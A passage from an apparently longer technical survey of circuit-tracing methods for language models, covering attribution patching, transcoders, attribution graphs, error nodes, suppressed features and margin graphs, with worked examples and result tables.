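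Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from a standard task. The model reads that two people went somewhere and one of them gave something away, and it has to name the recipient. The table lists the correlations for five of the eight models. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement up to scale.

| Model | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, RelP | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP |
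|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.874 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

A deliberately altered derivative can predict better than the real one because the real derivative is correct only for tiny changes, and swapping an entire layer's output is a large change. Nanda had already blamed the failures in the residual stream on normalization, and had found linear estimates unreliable for the first MLP of GPT-2 small. Marks and colleagues also had trouble with the first MLP in Pythia. For attention outputs, the altered derivative brought smaller gains, and in GPT-2 small the ordinary derivative did slightly better (0.979 against 0.962).

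The results are weakest for Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models. This is discouraging for models of that size, but Qwen2-7B is the only one that large, so it doesn't establish a trend.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also rebuilt the sparse feature circuits for verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Their circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, but finding them took only as much compute as plain attribution patching.

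### Training features so that few derivatives are large

All these methods take the SAEs as given and try to measure the relations between their features more accurately. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) changes the features instead. Ordinary SAE training makes few features active at a time but doesn't limit how many input features each output feature depends on, so the graph across an MLP can be dense even when few features are active.

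They train two TopK SAEs together, one on the MLP's input x and one on its output z. Decoding the input features, applying the MLP and encoding the result gives a function from input features to output features, whose Jacobian J contains one derivative for each pair. The training loss penalizes the size of these derivatives:

loss = (error in reconstructing x) + (error in reconstructing z) + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

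where k is the number of active features on each side and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With around 32,000 features per SAE and 1,000 tokens per training step, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But only k features are active on each side, so at most k × k entries per token can differ from zero, and a formula derived by hand supplies these with three matrix multiplications. Training a pair on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, against 33 for one ordinary SAE.

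With the penalty, far fewer derivatives were large than with ordinary SAEs, while the reconstructions became only slightly worse and the features remained about as interpretable. The researchers also tried the method on transformers with random weights, where it achieved much less sparsity. This suggests that the sparse relations reflect something the model learned and are not just a product of the penalty.

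A small derivative doesn't guarantee a small effect, as the inactive feature n in the small network showed. Farnik and colleagues therefore examined the function from input features to output features and found that it was mostly linear. If so, an edge weight across an MLP would also hold for large changes, which would remove much of the problem with curvature. But the finding concerns one MLP at a time, with no attention or normalization between the features. The Jacobian also covers only the features that are active on the current token, so it has no entry for an output feature that would become active after an intervention.

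### Joint effects, other prompts and hidden neurons

Better derivatives do not determine how to divide an effect that two sources produce only together. Integrated gradients gave each input of the conjunction half of the effect because both inputs moved at the same speed along a straight path. If a had moved first and b second, a would have received the whole effect and b nothing.

The literature on Shapley values has the same difficulty. A Shapley value is a contributor's average addition to the total over all the orders in which the contributors could join. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, compare several variants on a graph in which X₁ affects the output both directly and through X₂. Some variants allow only orders in which causes come before their effects, so X₁ always joins before X₂ and gets no share of the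 extra effect the two have together. Others credit only nodes without incoming edges, so X₂ gets no credit for what it contributes independently of X₁. Sun and colleagues propose treating the edges as the contributors, which avoids both results. No experiment on the network could show that one of these divisions is correct, because interventions reveal the separate effects and the joint effect but not how to divide the extra effect between X₁ and X₂.

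Each weight also depends on the prompts used to compute it. To describe a behaviour in general, Marks and colleagues average the weights over many examples, and for texts without a common template they first sum each feature's effects over all token positions. An edge that raises the metric on half the examples and lowers it on the other half then vanishes from the graph. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, which keeps such effects visible but discards their sign.

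Finally, an edge across an MLP does not identify the neurons that carried the effect. Leaving normalization aside, the derivative from an active feature s before the MLP to an active feature t after it is

∂t/∂s = Σ (weight from s into neuron j) × (slope of neuron j at its current input) × (weight from neuron j to t)

with one term for each neuron in the layer. A weight near zero may mean that no neuron connects the two features, or that hundreds do and cancel out. The slopes depend on everything else in the residual stream at that position, so even where two prompts give the same weight, different neurons may be responsible.

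## Edges made linear by replacing the MLP with a transcoder

Because the neurons' slopes depend on the whole residual stream, the weight of an edge across an MLP varies from prompt to prompt. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP is important for activating some feature after it. This doesn't establish whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature can be active on other prompts without the later one. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general result, but it no longer describes the connection's importance on any particular prompt.

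A transcoder bypasses the MLP's neurons by approximating the MLP's output from its input. Like an SAE feature, each transcoder feature has an encoder vector e and a decoder vector d. The feature's pre-activation is the dot product of e with the input, plus a bias. The transcoder multiplies d by the feature's activation and adds the result to its output.

A transcoder has the same architecture as an MLP with more neurons, including a nonlinear function in the same place. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that this function is acceptable, while the MLP's is an obstacle, because the transcoder's units are sparse and interpretable and so can be the nodes of the graph. The nonlinearity is then inside a node, and the only nonlinearities left between one MLP feature and the next are attention patterns and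 normalization.

### The factorization

Take a source feature s in one layer and a target feature t in a later layer, at the same token position. The target's pre-activation is

h_t = e_t · x + b_t

where x is the sum of everything that earlier layers have added to the stream. One term of this sum is the output of the source's MLP, which the transcoder approximates as a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation. The dot product with e_t distributes over the sum, so the source contributes

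z_s × (d_s · e_t)

The activation z_s varies with the input, but the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 2 contributes 1 and an activation of 6 contributes 3, whatever else is in the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues simplify by assuming that the transcoder approximates the MLP well, that normalization acts as multiplication by a constant, and that the target is active, which it must be for the contribution to count as part of its activation.

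The same algebra applies to attention once the attention pattern is fixed. A head that attends from the target's position to an earlier one multiplies the residual stream at the earlier position by an attention weight α and a fixed matrix W. A source feature at that position therefore contributes z_s × α × (Wd_s · e_t) to the target.

The fixed part is useful even without a prompt. The dot product of a feature's encoder with every token's embedding shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of mostly Polish surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether they could identify features without reading any text that activated them. For one feature in layer 8, the edges led to semicolon features at the current token, a year feature one token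 earlier, a surname feature two tokens earlier and an opening parenthesis six tokens earlier. They guessed that the feature was active on semicolons between citations, and confirmed this by reading the text that activated it.

They also tested whether transcoder features describe a computation with fewer units than neurons do, using 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a later year. In one important MLP, they zeroed all but the k features, or all but the k neurons, that varied most. The features preserved the behaviour better than the neurons did until k reached 24. The 24th feature promoted all years about equally, and performance dropped sharply when it was included.

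The advantage over neurons may be smaller for other features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders: Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise* (2026) examines a prompt that a model completes with "red". With one set of transcoders, the pruned graph contained only features related to three particular neurons. Another transcoder had features specific to the word "red", but combinations of four neurons were enough to reconstruct the decoders of two of them. When a feature is a combination of so few neurons, following the neurons themselves would have been feasible.

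### Linear edges between nonlinear nodes

Ge and colleagues arrive at the same factorization and build a complete graph around it for GPT-2 small. They train SAEs for the token embeddings and attention outputs and transcoders for the MLPs, so everything a layer adds to the stream becomes a sum of features plus an error. The activation of node u is then

a_u = ReLU(Σ k_vu a_v)

where the sum runs over the nodes v with an edge to u, and k_vu is the weight of the edge. They call this a linear computation graph, but only the edges are linear. They point out that an indirect effect need not be, because every node along the way has a ReLU that can block it.

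One example is a feature that is active inside square brackets. On strings such as "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", the activation of this bracket-interior feature comes mainly from an earlier feature for the opening bracket, which contributes 104 percent of it at "1", 103 percent at "2" and 314 percent at "3". Contributions can exceed 100 percent because other contributions are negative. At "3", one bracket has already closed, and a feature for the closing bracket suppresses the bracket-interior feature.

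Ge and colleagues also prove that the output node's activation is the sum of contributions from the leaves, the nodes without incoming edges. Each leaf contributes its activation times the derivative of the output node with respect to it. The small network from the earlier sections shows that the leaves have to include the biases. Its only input is a = 2, and the derivative of the target t with respect to a is 2.5, so the input contributes 5, but t is 3. The bias of −1 in m = ReLU(a − 1) reaches t through a weight of 2 and contributes the remaining −2.

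The theorem lets Ge and colleagues calculate how much of an output a pruned graph accounts for without running the model again. They prune during the backward pass, stopping the derivative at each weak node when they reach it, so that no earlier node is credited with effects along a path missing from the final graph. On 20 prompts that require naming the recipient of a gift, this preserved more of the correct logit than pruning afterwards. They consider it an advantage that the calculation avoids ablations, which can trigger backup components. But the calculation only divides up the output of a single run, so it can't predict what the model would do if the pruned parts were removed.

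### Building the local replacement model

A model with transcoders in place of its MLPs is only an approximation of the original. Ameisen and colleagues ran such a replacement model with their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, on prompts that the original completes correctly but not too confidently. The two models agreed on the most likely next token in half the cases. To study the original's behaviour on a particular prompt, they build a corrected version, the local replacement model:

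1. Run the original model on the prompt and record all its internal vectors, attention patterns and normalization divisors.
2. Replace each MLP with transcoder features.
3. At every layer and position, add the difference between the recorded MLP output and the features' reconstruction of it. This error term is a constant.
4. Hold the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their recorded values.

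On this prompt, every internal vector and every logit now equals the original model's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which traces circuits in the same way, notes that the match holds only for this input, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is also not evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always output zero would match too, since its error terms would be the MLP outputs.

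The weight of the edge from s to t is

A_st = a_s × (d_s · J e_t)

where a_s is the source's activation and J is a Jacobian, which accounts for everything that can happen to the source's output on its way to the target. (The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues let a feature write to several layers, so their formula also sums over its decoders.) The program computes J with a backward pass through the original model, with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization divisors. Without the stop-gradient on the MLPs, the derivative would also pass through their neurons, and the direct edge would include mediated effects.

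The remaining effect of a source on a target is a sum over routes. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies it by an attention weight and a fixed matrix. If two attention layers lie between a source and a target at the same position, the sum includes the route straight along the stream, routes through a head in only one of the layers, and routes through a head in both. If the source and target are at different positions, every route needs at least one head. In Ge and colleagues' graph, attention outputs have their own features, so an influence through two attention layers is a chain through those features. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph, the same influence is part of one direct edge.

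A backward pass from the target's encoder vector sums over all routes to the target, so they don't have to be listed individually. The dot product of the result with a_s d_s, an earlier feature's activation times its decoder vector, gives the weight of the edge from that feature. For a token embedding or an error, the vector itself replaces a_s d_s. Each target needs one backward pass, so computation grows with the number of active features.

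Since every operation between the nodes is now linear, the edges fully account for the target:

h_t = (sum of A_st over all sources s) + bias

The bias is the target's own, plus whatever the constant vectors of earlier layers contribute. The encoders of Ameisen and colleagues have no bias term. In their printed version of the equation, the sum runs over the weights alone, without the source activations. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, include the activations but leave out their encoders' biases. The small network shows that both are necessary:

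| Target | Incoming edges | Bias | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 2 × 1 = 2 from a | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| n | 2 × (−1) = −2 from a | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| t | 1 from a, 2 from m, 0 from n | 0 | 3 | not applied |

### Where the exactness ends

The equation gives a pre-activation exactly on the recorded prompt. A direct edge also predicts how its target changes when the source changes and every other node keeps its value. If a falls from 2 to 0 while m and n stay at 1 and 0, t falls by 1, as the edge from a to t predicts. In the local replacement model, this prediction holds for changes of any size, whereas a derivative through the original MLP is reliable only for small changes.

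When m and n are allowed to change, t falls by 6. The edges from a to m and n still correctly predict the pre-activations, which become −1 and 1, but the graph doesn't quantify the effect of the two ReLUs inside the nodes.

The local replacement model does contain these activation functions. Running the small network with a set to zero gives the correct value of −3 for t, although nobody could read that value off the edges. Linearity therefore makes the direct effects simple, and all the difficulty of nonlinear mediation lies in the chains.

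The direct edges are exact for the transcoder, but not necessarily for the MLP it replaces. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function from the MLP's, and would then respond differently to unusual inputs. They add that experiments with frozen attention will almost certainly confirm the direct edges, since these follow from fixed weights, so the informative results are the effects further downstream.

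### Weights that hold for every prompt

The dot product d_s · e_t is a virtual weight in the sense of Elhage and colleagues. It covers only the direct path through the residual stream, because paths through attention also depend on the prompt's attention patterns. In principle, a table of all virtual weights would describe how features interact on every input, without a separate graph for each prompt.

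Ameisen and colleagues found many of the largest entries hard to interpret. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear relation to games. They attribute this to interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and almost every pair has a nonzero dot product. If two features are never active on the same input, the weight between them has no effect, however large it is.

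To estimate how common this is, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and compared the features' virtual weights with their activations on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million weights, all of which were positive, a significant share connected features that were never active together. Some of these pairs may be active together on text outside the sample, so the researchers call the result suggestive.

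Their remedy is to multiply the virtual weight V by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They consider two versions:

- expected residual attribution (ERA) = V × E[a_s, counted only where t is active]
- target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

E stands for the average over many tokens. Suppose V is 0.5 and, on four tokens, the source's activations are 2, 4, 8 and 0 and the target's are 1, 3, 0 and 0. ERA is then 0.5 × (2 + 4)/4 = 0.75, and TWERA is 0.5 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 3)/(1 + 3) = 1.75. Adding 996 tokens on which neither feature is active reduces ERA to 0.003 but leaves TWERA unchanged, so TWERA doesn't penalize connections to rarely active targets. TWERA also gives more weight to strong activations of the target, which is useful because weak ones often have no clear meaning.

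Many more of the game feature's connections made sense when sorted by TWERA. But some virtual weights close to zero received high scores, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together, not only on how the model connects them. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Insights* that this makes the result depend on the choice of dataset.

TWERA also handles suppression badly. In the small network, the virtual weight from a to n is −1. If a is always either 0 or at least 1, n is active only when a is 0. Because the suppression is complete, the product of their activations is always zero, and so is the TWERA. Any filter that discards pairs that are never active together has this problem.

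Restricting the subject matter is another way to reduce interference. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed features for sums ending in 5.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use no activation statistics. Their method, WeightLens, keeps a virtual weight only if it is at least three standard deviations from the average for that layer. WeightLens takes a feature's candidate tokens from the earlier features connected to it by these weights, then runs the model on each candidate and discards those that don't activate the feature. This second step is essential because Ameisen and colleagues found that even extreme weights may be interference. It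 confirms that a token activates the feature, but not that the influence passed through the connection that suggested the token. WeightLens works only for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. For other features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use edges computed on individual prompts.

### What error nodes hide

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because their values are recorded constants in the local replacement model. An error is the MLP's output minus the transcoder's, and both depend on the input, so changing an earlier feature usually changes the error. The graph omits this influence. Error nodes in Marks and colleagues' graphs do have incoming edges, because the derivatives used to compute those edges pass through the original layers.

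Suppose the transcoder for the small network had no feature for m. The contribution of 2 from m to the target t would become an error. The edges into t would still add up to 3, with 1 from a and 2 from the error, so the missing feature could not be detected from the sum. But the chain from a through m would be gone, so the first-order total effect of a would appear to be 1 instead of 5.

In a severe case reported by Ameisen and colleagues, a model refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization ("TAhT SEaRChEs"), and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed that features related to refusal were active at the start of the answer but not how they had become active. Large errors are expected on text so unlike the transcoder's training data, but someone investigating a jailbreak would most want to trace unusual requests like this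 one.

Two scores measure how much the transcoder's errors affect the graph. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to tokens. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", with a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was 0.78 but replacement was only 0.37. Replacement is lower because some influence is lost to errors at each step back toward the tokens. If a fifth of each node's input came from errors, only about half the influence would remain after three steps (0.8³ = 0.51).

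Pruning can make some errors easy to miss. Ge and colleagues remove all errors before they look for a circuit, arguing that nobody can interpret them. The remaining graph is readable from end to end, but its edges no longer add up to the model's actual activations.

### circuit-tracer and the extensions to other models

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that implements the method of Ameisen and colleagues. It keeps the frozen attention and normalization, the single backward pass per target, and the error nodes. By default, it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer account for 95 percent of the probability. Users can also trace back from the difference between two logits to examine only why the model gave one token a higher logit than the other. The library includes transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen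 models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier public tools supported models only up to 2 billion.

Hanna and colleagues describe the edges of transcoder circuits as exact and more accurate than those of SAE circuits. This is true of direct effects once the nonlinearities are frozen.

The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, and a table of all their edges soon becomes too big to fit in memory. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* therefore limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features. The remaining edges are still correct, but they may no longer add up to the target's pre-activation.

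Yang and colleagues apply the formula almost unchanged to Gemma-3-4B, which processes an image as 256 tokens alongside the text. They train one TopK transcoder per layer, with 48 active features at each position, and keep the error nodes.

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) study how image models recognize ideas in icons, such as "angry" from fire. They differentiate the target's activation instead of its pre-activation, which gives the same result as long as the target is active. They also average activations over image patches. They follow only positive edges, so their graphs cannot show suppression. For the bracket feature of Ge and colleagues, such a graph would include the opening bracket and omit the closing one.

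*DifFRACT* (2026) studies a diffusion transformer, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. Such a model multiplies each MLP's output by a vector of gates before adding it to the residual stream. The edge formula therefore applies the gates to a feature's decoder vector and to the MLP's error, but not to the input embeddings. Because the gates vary with the denoising step, each graph describes only one step, and the product of decoder and encoder alone no longer gives a weight that holds for every input.

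*ADAG* (2026) shows that linear edges don't require a transcoder. Its nodes are the model's own MLP neurons, so there are no reconstruction errors. It leaves the forward pass intact and changes only the backward pass, so that the model becomes linear around the given prompt. However, single neurons are often hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons are easier to interpret the more strongly they are active. Ignoring weaker activations can make neurons about as interpretable as the features of the team's smallest transcoders, but it also discards part of the MLP's output. *ADAG* tries to make neurons easier to interpret by automatically grouping them and describing each group in words.

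*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) departs furthest from this approach. It compares a base model with a version trained to reason, using features that represent only the difference between the two models' MLPs. The base model's MLPs stay in place, so an edge between two of these features includes indirect effects that pass through those MLPs' neurons. This suits a graph meant to explain only what the extra training changed. But the edges again depend on the slopes of many neurons on a particular prompt, a dependence that transcoders were meant to remove.

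## Features that switch on or off under an intervention

A transcoder makes the direct edges linear, but every feature still has an activation function that can switch it on or off. An attribution graph normally includes only features active on the prompt, because each edge's weight is proportional to its source's activation and an inactive feature therefore contributes nothing to the output that the graph explains. This is why n, which a suppresses, had no node in the small network from the earlier sections.

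The missing explanation for any single inactive feature is easy to compute, because edges end at pre-activations and inactive features have pre-activations too. A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can therefore add it to the graph, but it is hard to know which of tens of millions to add. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that starting from a suspicion loses one advantage of the graphs, which is that people can explore them without a hypothesis.

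Another reason suppression is harder to see than promotion is that an inactive ReLU feature has an activation of zero whether the suppression is weak or strong. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), who studied suppression in vision models, argue that this asymmetry makes standard interpretability tools poorly suited to it. They look instead for images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time.

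### The "can't answer" features of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a case of suppression in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologized that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. In the graph for the first token of the apology, features related to sports promote naming a sport, but a stronger path promotes the apology. That path consists mainly of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant questions the premise of a request or admits that it lacks information. Features that respond to almost any user-assistant conversation activate them directly, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names also activate them directly.

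When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". A graph of the active features can show what promoted this answer, but not what prevented the apology. Lindsey and colleagues already knew the "can't answer" features from the Batkin prompt, so they traced back from those features on the Jordan prompt. All of them were inactive or less active than on the Batkin prompt. Features related to Michael Jordan had activated features for known entities and known answers, which had negative edges to the "can't answer" features.

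The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be large relative to the features' original activations to produce interesting effects, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. The experiments therefore support the direction of the negative edges better than their size.

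The same features help explain why the model, when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-answer and known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognized the name but had no answer. Strongly inhibiting these features made the "can't answer" features more active, and eventually the model declined to answer. The active features alone might explain why the model chose this paper, but not why it answered instead of declining.

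*What is Missing?* (2026) describes a similar problem with neurons that respond to the absence of a concept. Attributions on an ordinary input show no strong negative contributions, because the concept that would suppress the neuron isn't there. When the researchers inserted the concept, for example as a green pixel in a toy image, strong negative contributions appeared. As in Batkin and Jordan's work, revealing the suppression took two inputs.

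Suppressors also matter when changing a model's output. In an image generator, *DifFRACT* traces negative edges to features that suppress a competing concept. Switching the image to that concept requires intervening on both the concept already present and the features that suppress the new one.

### Searching for suppressed features

Ameisen and colleagues expect paired prompts to be important in many future analyses. The researcher picks prompts that differ in the relevant respect and examines the features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This narrows tens of millions of candidate features to those active on a few prompts, but the researcher needs to know in advance which comparison to make.

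Comparing two graphs may still yield far too many candidates. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) kept the prompt the same and edited the model's weights to change one fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Across 500 edits, 94.4 percent of the feature nodes in the new graph had been inactive in the old one. They then kept only nodes whose change in activation exceeded the 99th percentile of changes on control prompts about unedited facts, which left 14.0 percent. Editing the weights also made the transcoder fit the model less well on the edited fact, so an ordinary pair of prompts might produce fewer differences. But the result shows that a feature's absence from one of two graphs is weak evidence that it matters.

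Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, which would not require a second prompt. A prompt of 20 tokens with a hundred active features each would need about 2,000 ablations, and each ablation would require computing the pre-activations of tens of millions of features. The search would also miss any feature with two suppressors if either one were enough to keep it inactive. Testing all pairs of ablations would take about 2 million runs. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, consider exhaustive ablation infeasible and use recorded activation statistics to narrow the candidates before ablating any.

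*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates how many effects a partial search can find in models trained on biological data about individual cells. In the main experiment, the researchers ablated only 120 features, 30 from each source layer, and found 52,116 significant effects on 26,338 later features. About a fifth of these effects were increases, which the paper attributes to release from suppression. A feature that increased may already have been active, so this is not a count of features that switched on.

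Searching with derivatives takes less computation. An inactive feature's pre-activation has a derivative with respect to each active source, so a program can predict how much ablating a source will raise the pre-activation and whether the feature will then become active. Li developed this idea for pairs of SAEs in neighbouring layers.

### Margins and the margin graph

A feature's margin is how far its pre-activation is from the point where the feature would switch on or off, with all other pre-activations held fixed. In a TopK SAE, that point depends on the competition. Let p_j be the pre-activation of feature j, θ_k the kth largest pre-activation (the cutoff) and θ_k+1 the next largest. Then:

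- margin of an active feature = p_j − max(θ_k+1, 0)
- margin of an inactive feature = p_j − max(θ_k, 0)

The zeros are there because TopK never keeps a negative pre-activation. Apart from ties, the margin is positive if the feature is active and negative if it isn't. For a ReLU feature the margin is p_j, and for a JumpReLU feature it is p_j minus the feature's threshold.

Now suppose that an intervention multiplies the activation u of one feature in the earlier SAE by a factor α, where α = 0 is an ablation. The first-order estimate of the change in p_j is (α − 1) × u × w_j, where w_j is the derivative of p_j with respect to u through the transformer block between the two SAEs. Li compares two ways of turning these estimates into activations:

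- The standard graph adds each estimated change to the activation of a feature that was active before the intervention, and leaves all other features at zero.
- The margin graph adds the estimated changes to the pre-activations of all features, active or not, and then applies TopK again.

As an example with invented numbers, let the later SAE have four features and k = 2. The earlier feature has an activation of 2, and its derivatives to P, Q, R and S are 0.1, 0.3, −0.05 and −0.5. Ablating it has the following predicted effects:

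| Feature | Pre-activation before | Margin | Predicted change | Pre-activation after | Activation, standard graph | Activation, margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Q | 3.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| R | 2.8 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |
| S | 1.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

If the block is exactly linear along the intervention, the margin graph is correct. Q falls out of the top two and R replaces it. R's pre-activation moves by only 0.1, but its activation jumps from 0 to 2.9. The standard graph misses this jump and leaves Q active.

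Li scores a prediction by its relative error, the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true change in activations. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting no change scores 1. Here the true changes are −0.2, −3, +2.9 and 0, and the standard graph predicts −0.2, −0.6, 0 and 0. Its relative error is √(2.4² + 2.9²) / √(0.2² + 3² + 2.9²) ≈ 0.90, only slightly better than predicting no change.

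S rises the most but stays inactive because it starts too far below the cutoff. R rises by less than its margin, so it would have stayed inactive if Q had not fallen. A program that compared the new pre-activations with the old cutoff of 3.0 would wrongly leave both Q and R inactive.

The standard graph's accuracy also depends on the size of the intervention. The graph is exact until the intervention removes about 29 percent of the earlier feature's activation (0.2/0.7), at which point Q and R change places. With ReLU instead of TopK, all four features would stay active, and the standard graph would be exact for an intervention of any size.

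### What happens in real SAEs

Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs, four from versions of Pythia-70M and one from Pythia-160M. The SAEs in each pair are on the residual stream at consecutive layers. At 512 token positions from held-out text, Li scaled each active feature in the earlier SAE, one at a time, to 0, 0.5 and 0.9 times its original activation and computed the exact result.

Ablating one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the pair. When the set of active features changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in activations, on average. The activation of each of these features typically changed 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as its pre-activation. Scaling the feature to 0.9 of its original value changed the set in only 19 to 25 percent of cases.

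In a public pair of ReLU SAEs, an ablation moved at least one feature across zero in 69 percent of cases, not much less often than in the TopK SAEs, but the features that crossed accounted for a smaller share of the squared change, only 5 percent. The share is smaller because a ReLU activation rises gradually from zero, while a TopK activation jumps from zero to about the cutoff. The ReLU and TopK SAEs also differ in their training, so this comparison alone doesn't precisely measure the difference between the activation functions.

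The table lists the median relative errors:

| SAE pair | Standard graph, feature set to zero | Margin graph, feature set to zero | Standard graph, feature scaled to 0.9 | Margin graph, feature scaled to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 0.803 | 0.073 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 0.784 | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
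| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 (ReLU) | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The standard graph is already accurate for the ReLU pair, but for ablations in TopK SAEs it does little better than predicting no change. Suppression can still matter in ReLU features, because a strong enough intervention can raise one far above zero, as happens to n in the small network. But when one feature changes and the next SAE is only a layer away, few ReLU features move far past zero.

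Most of the margin graph's improvement comes from selecting features again with a new cutoff. Li also tested a version that considers every feature but compares each one with the old cutoff, which is the mistake described in the example. On the main pair, layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this version had a median error of 0.516 over all three strengths, compared with 0.564 for the standard graph and 0.033 for the margin graph.

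Better derivatives don't help much without a new selection. Computing the attention weights exactly, as AtP\* does, lowered the standard graph's error on the main pair only from 0.564 to 0.552. Adding a new selection lowered it to 0.024. Integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along the intervention, had an error of 0.000028 with five points and a new selection, because the averaged derivative gives nearly the exact pre-activations and TopK then selects the active features from them. However, it needs five derivative calculations for each intervention, while the margin graph reuses one calculation per source feature at every strength.

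These results matter for finding suppressed features. On the main pair, 82 percent of the features that the margin graph predicted would switch on did so, and it found 83 percent of all those that switched on. Neither the margins nor the predicted increases would be enough alone. When Li supplied the correct number of features that switched on, choosing those with the smallest margins was right 43 percent of the time, choosing those with the largest predicted increases was right 2.6 percent of the time, and using the margin graph's ranking was right 85 percent of the time.

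However, a feature that switches on in a TopK SAE after an ablation was not necessarily suppressed before it. In the example, the ablated feature barely suppressed R, which was inactive because Q outranked it. A list of the features that switch on therefore mixes features that the ablation freed from suppression with features that were just below the top-k cutoff. The "can't answer" features are a clearer case of suppression because their transcoder uses JumpReLU, so its features don't compete for a limited number of active places.

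The cutoff also makes graphs from different training runs look less alike than they are. Li trained several SAEs from different random seeds and expressed each feature vector of one as a combination of a few feature vectors of another. These combinations reproduced 85 percent of the first graph, measured by its squared weights between active features, when they could use all of the second SAE's features, but 47 percent when they could use only the active ones. Adding back the 10 percent of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73 percent of the difference. Which features appear in a graph of active features therefore depends partly on the random seed used in training.

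### Better activations, worse outputs

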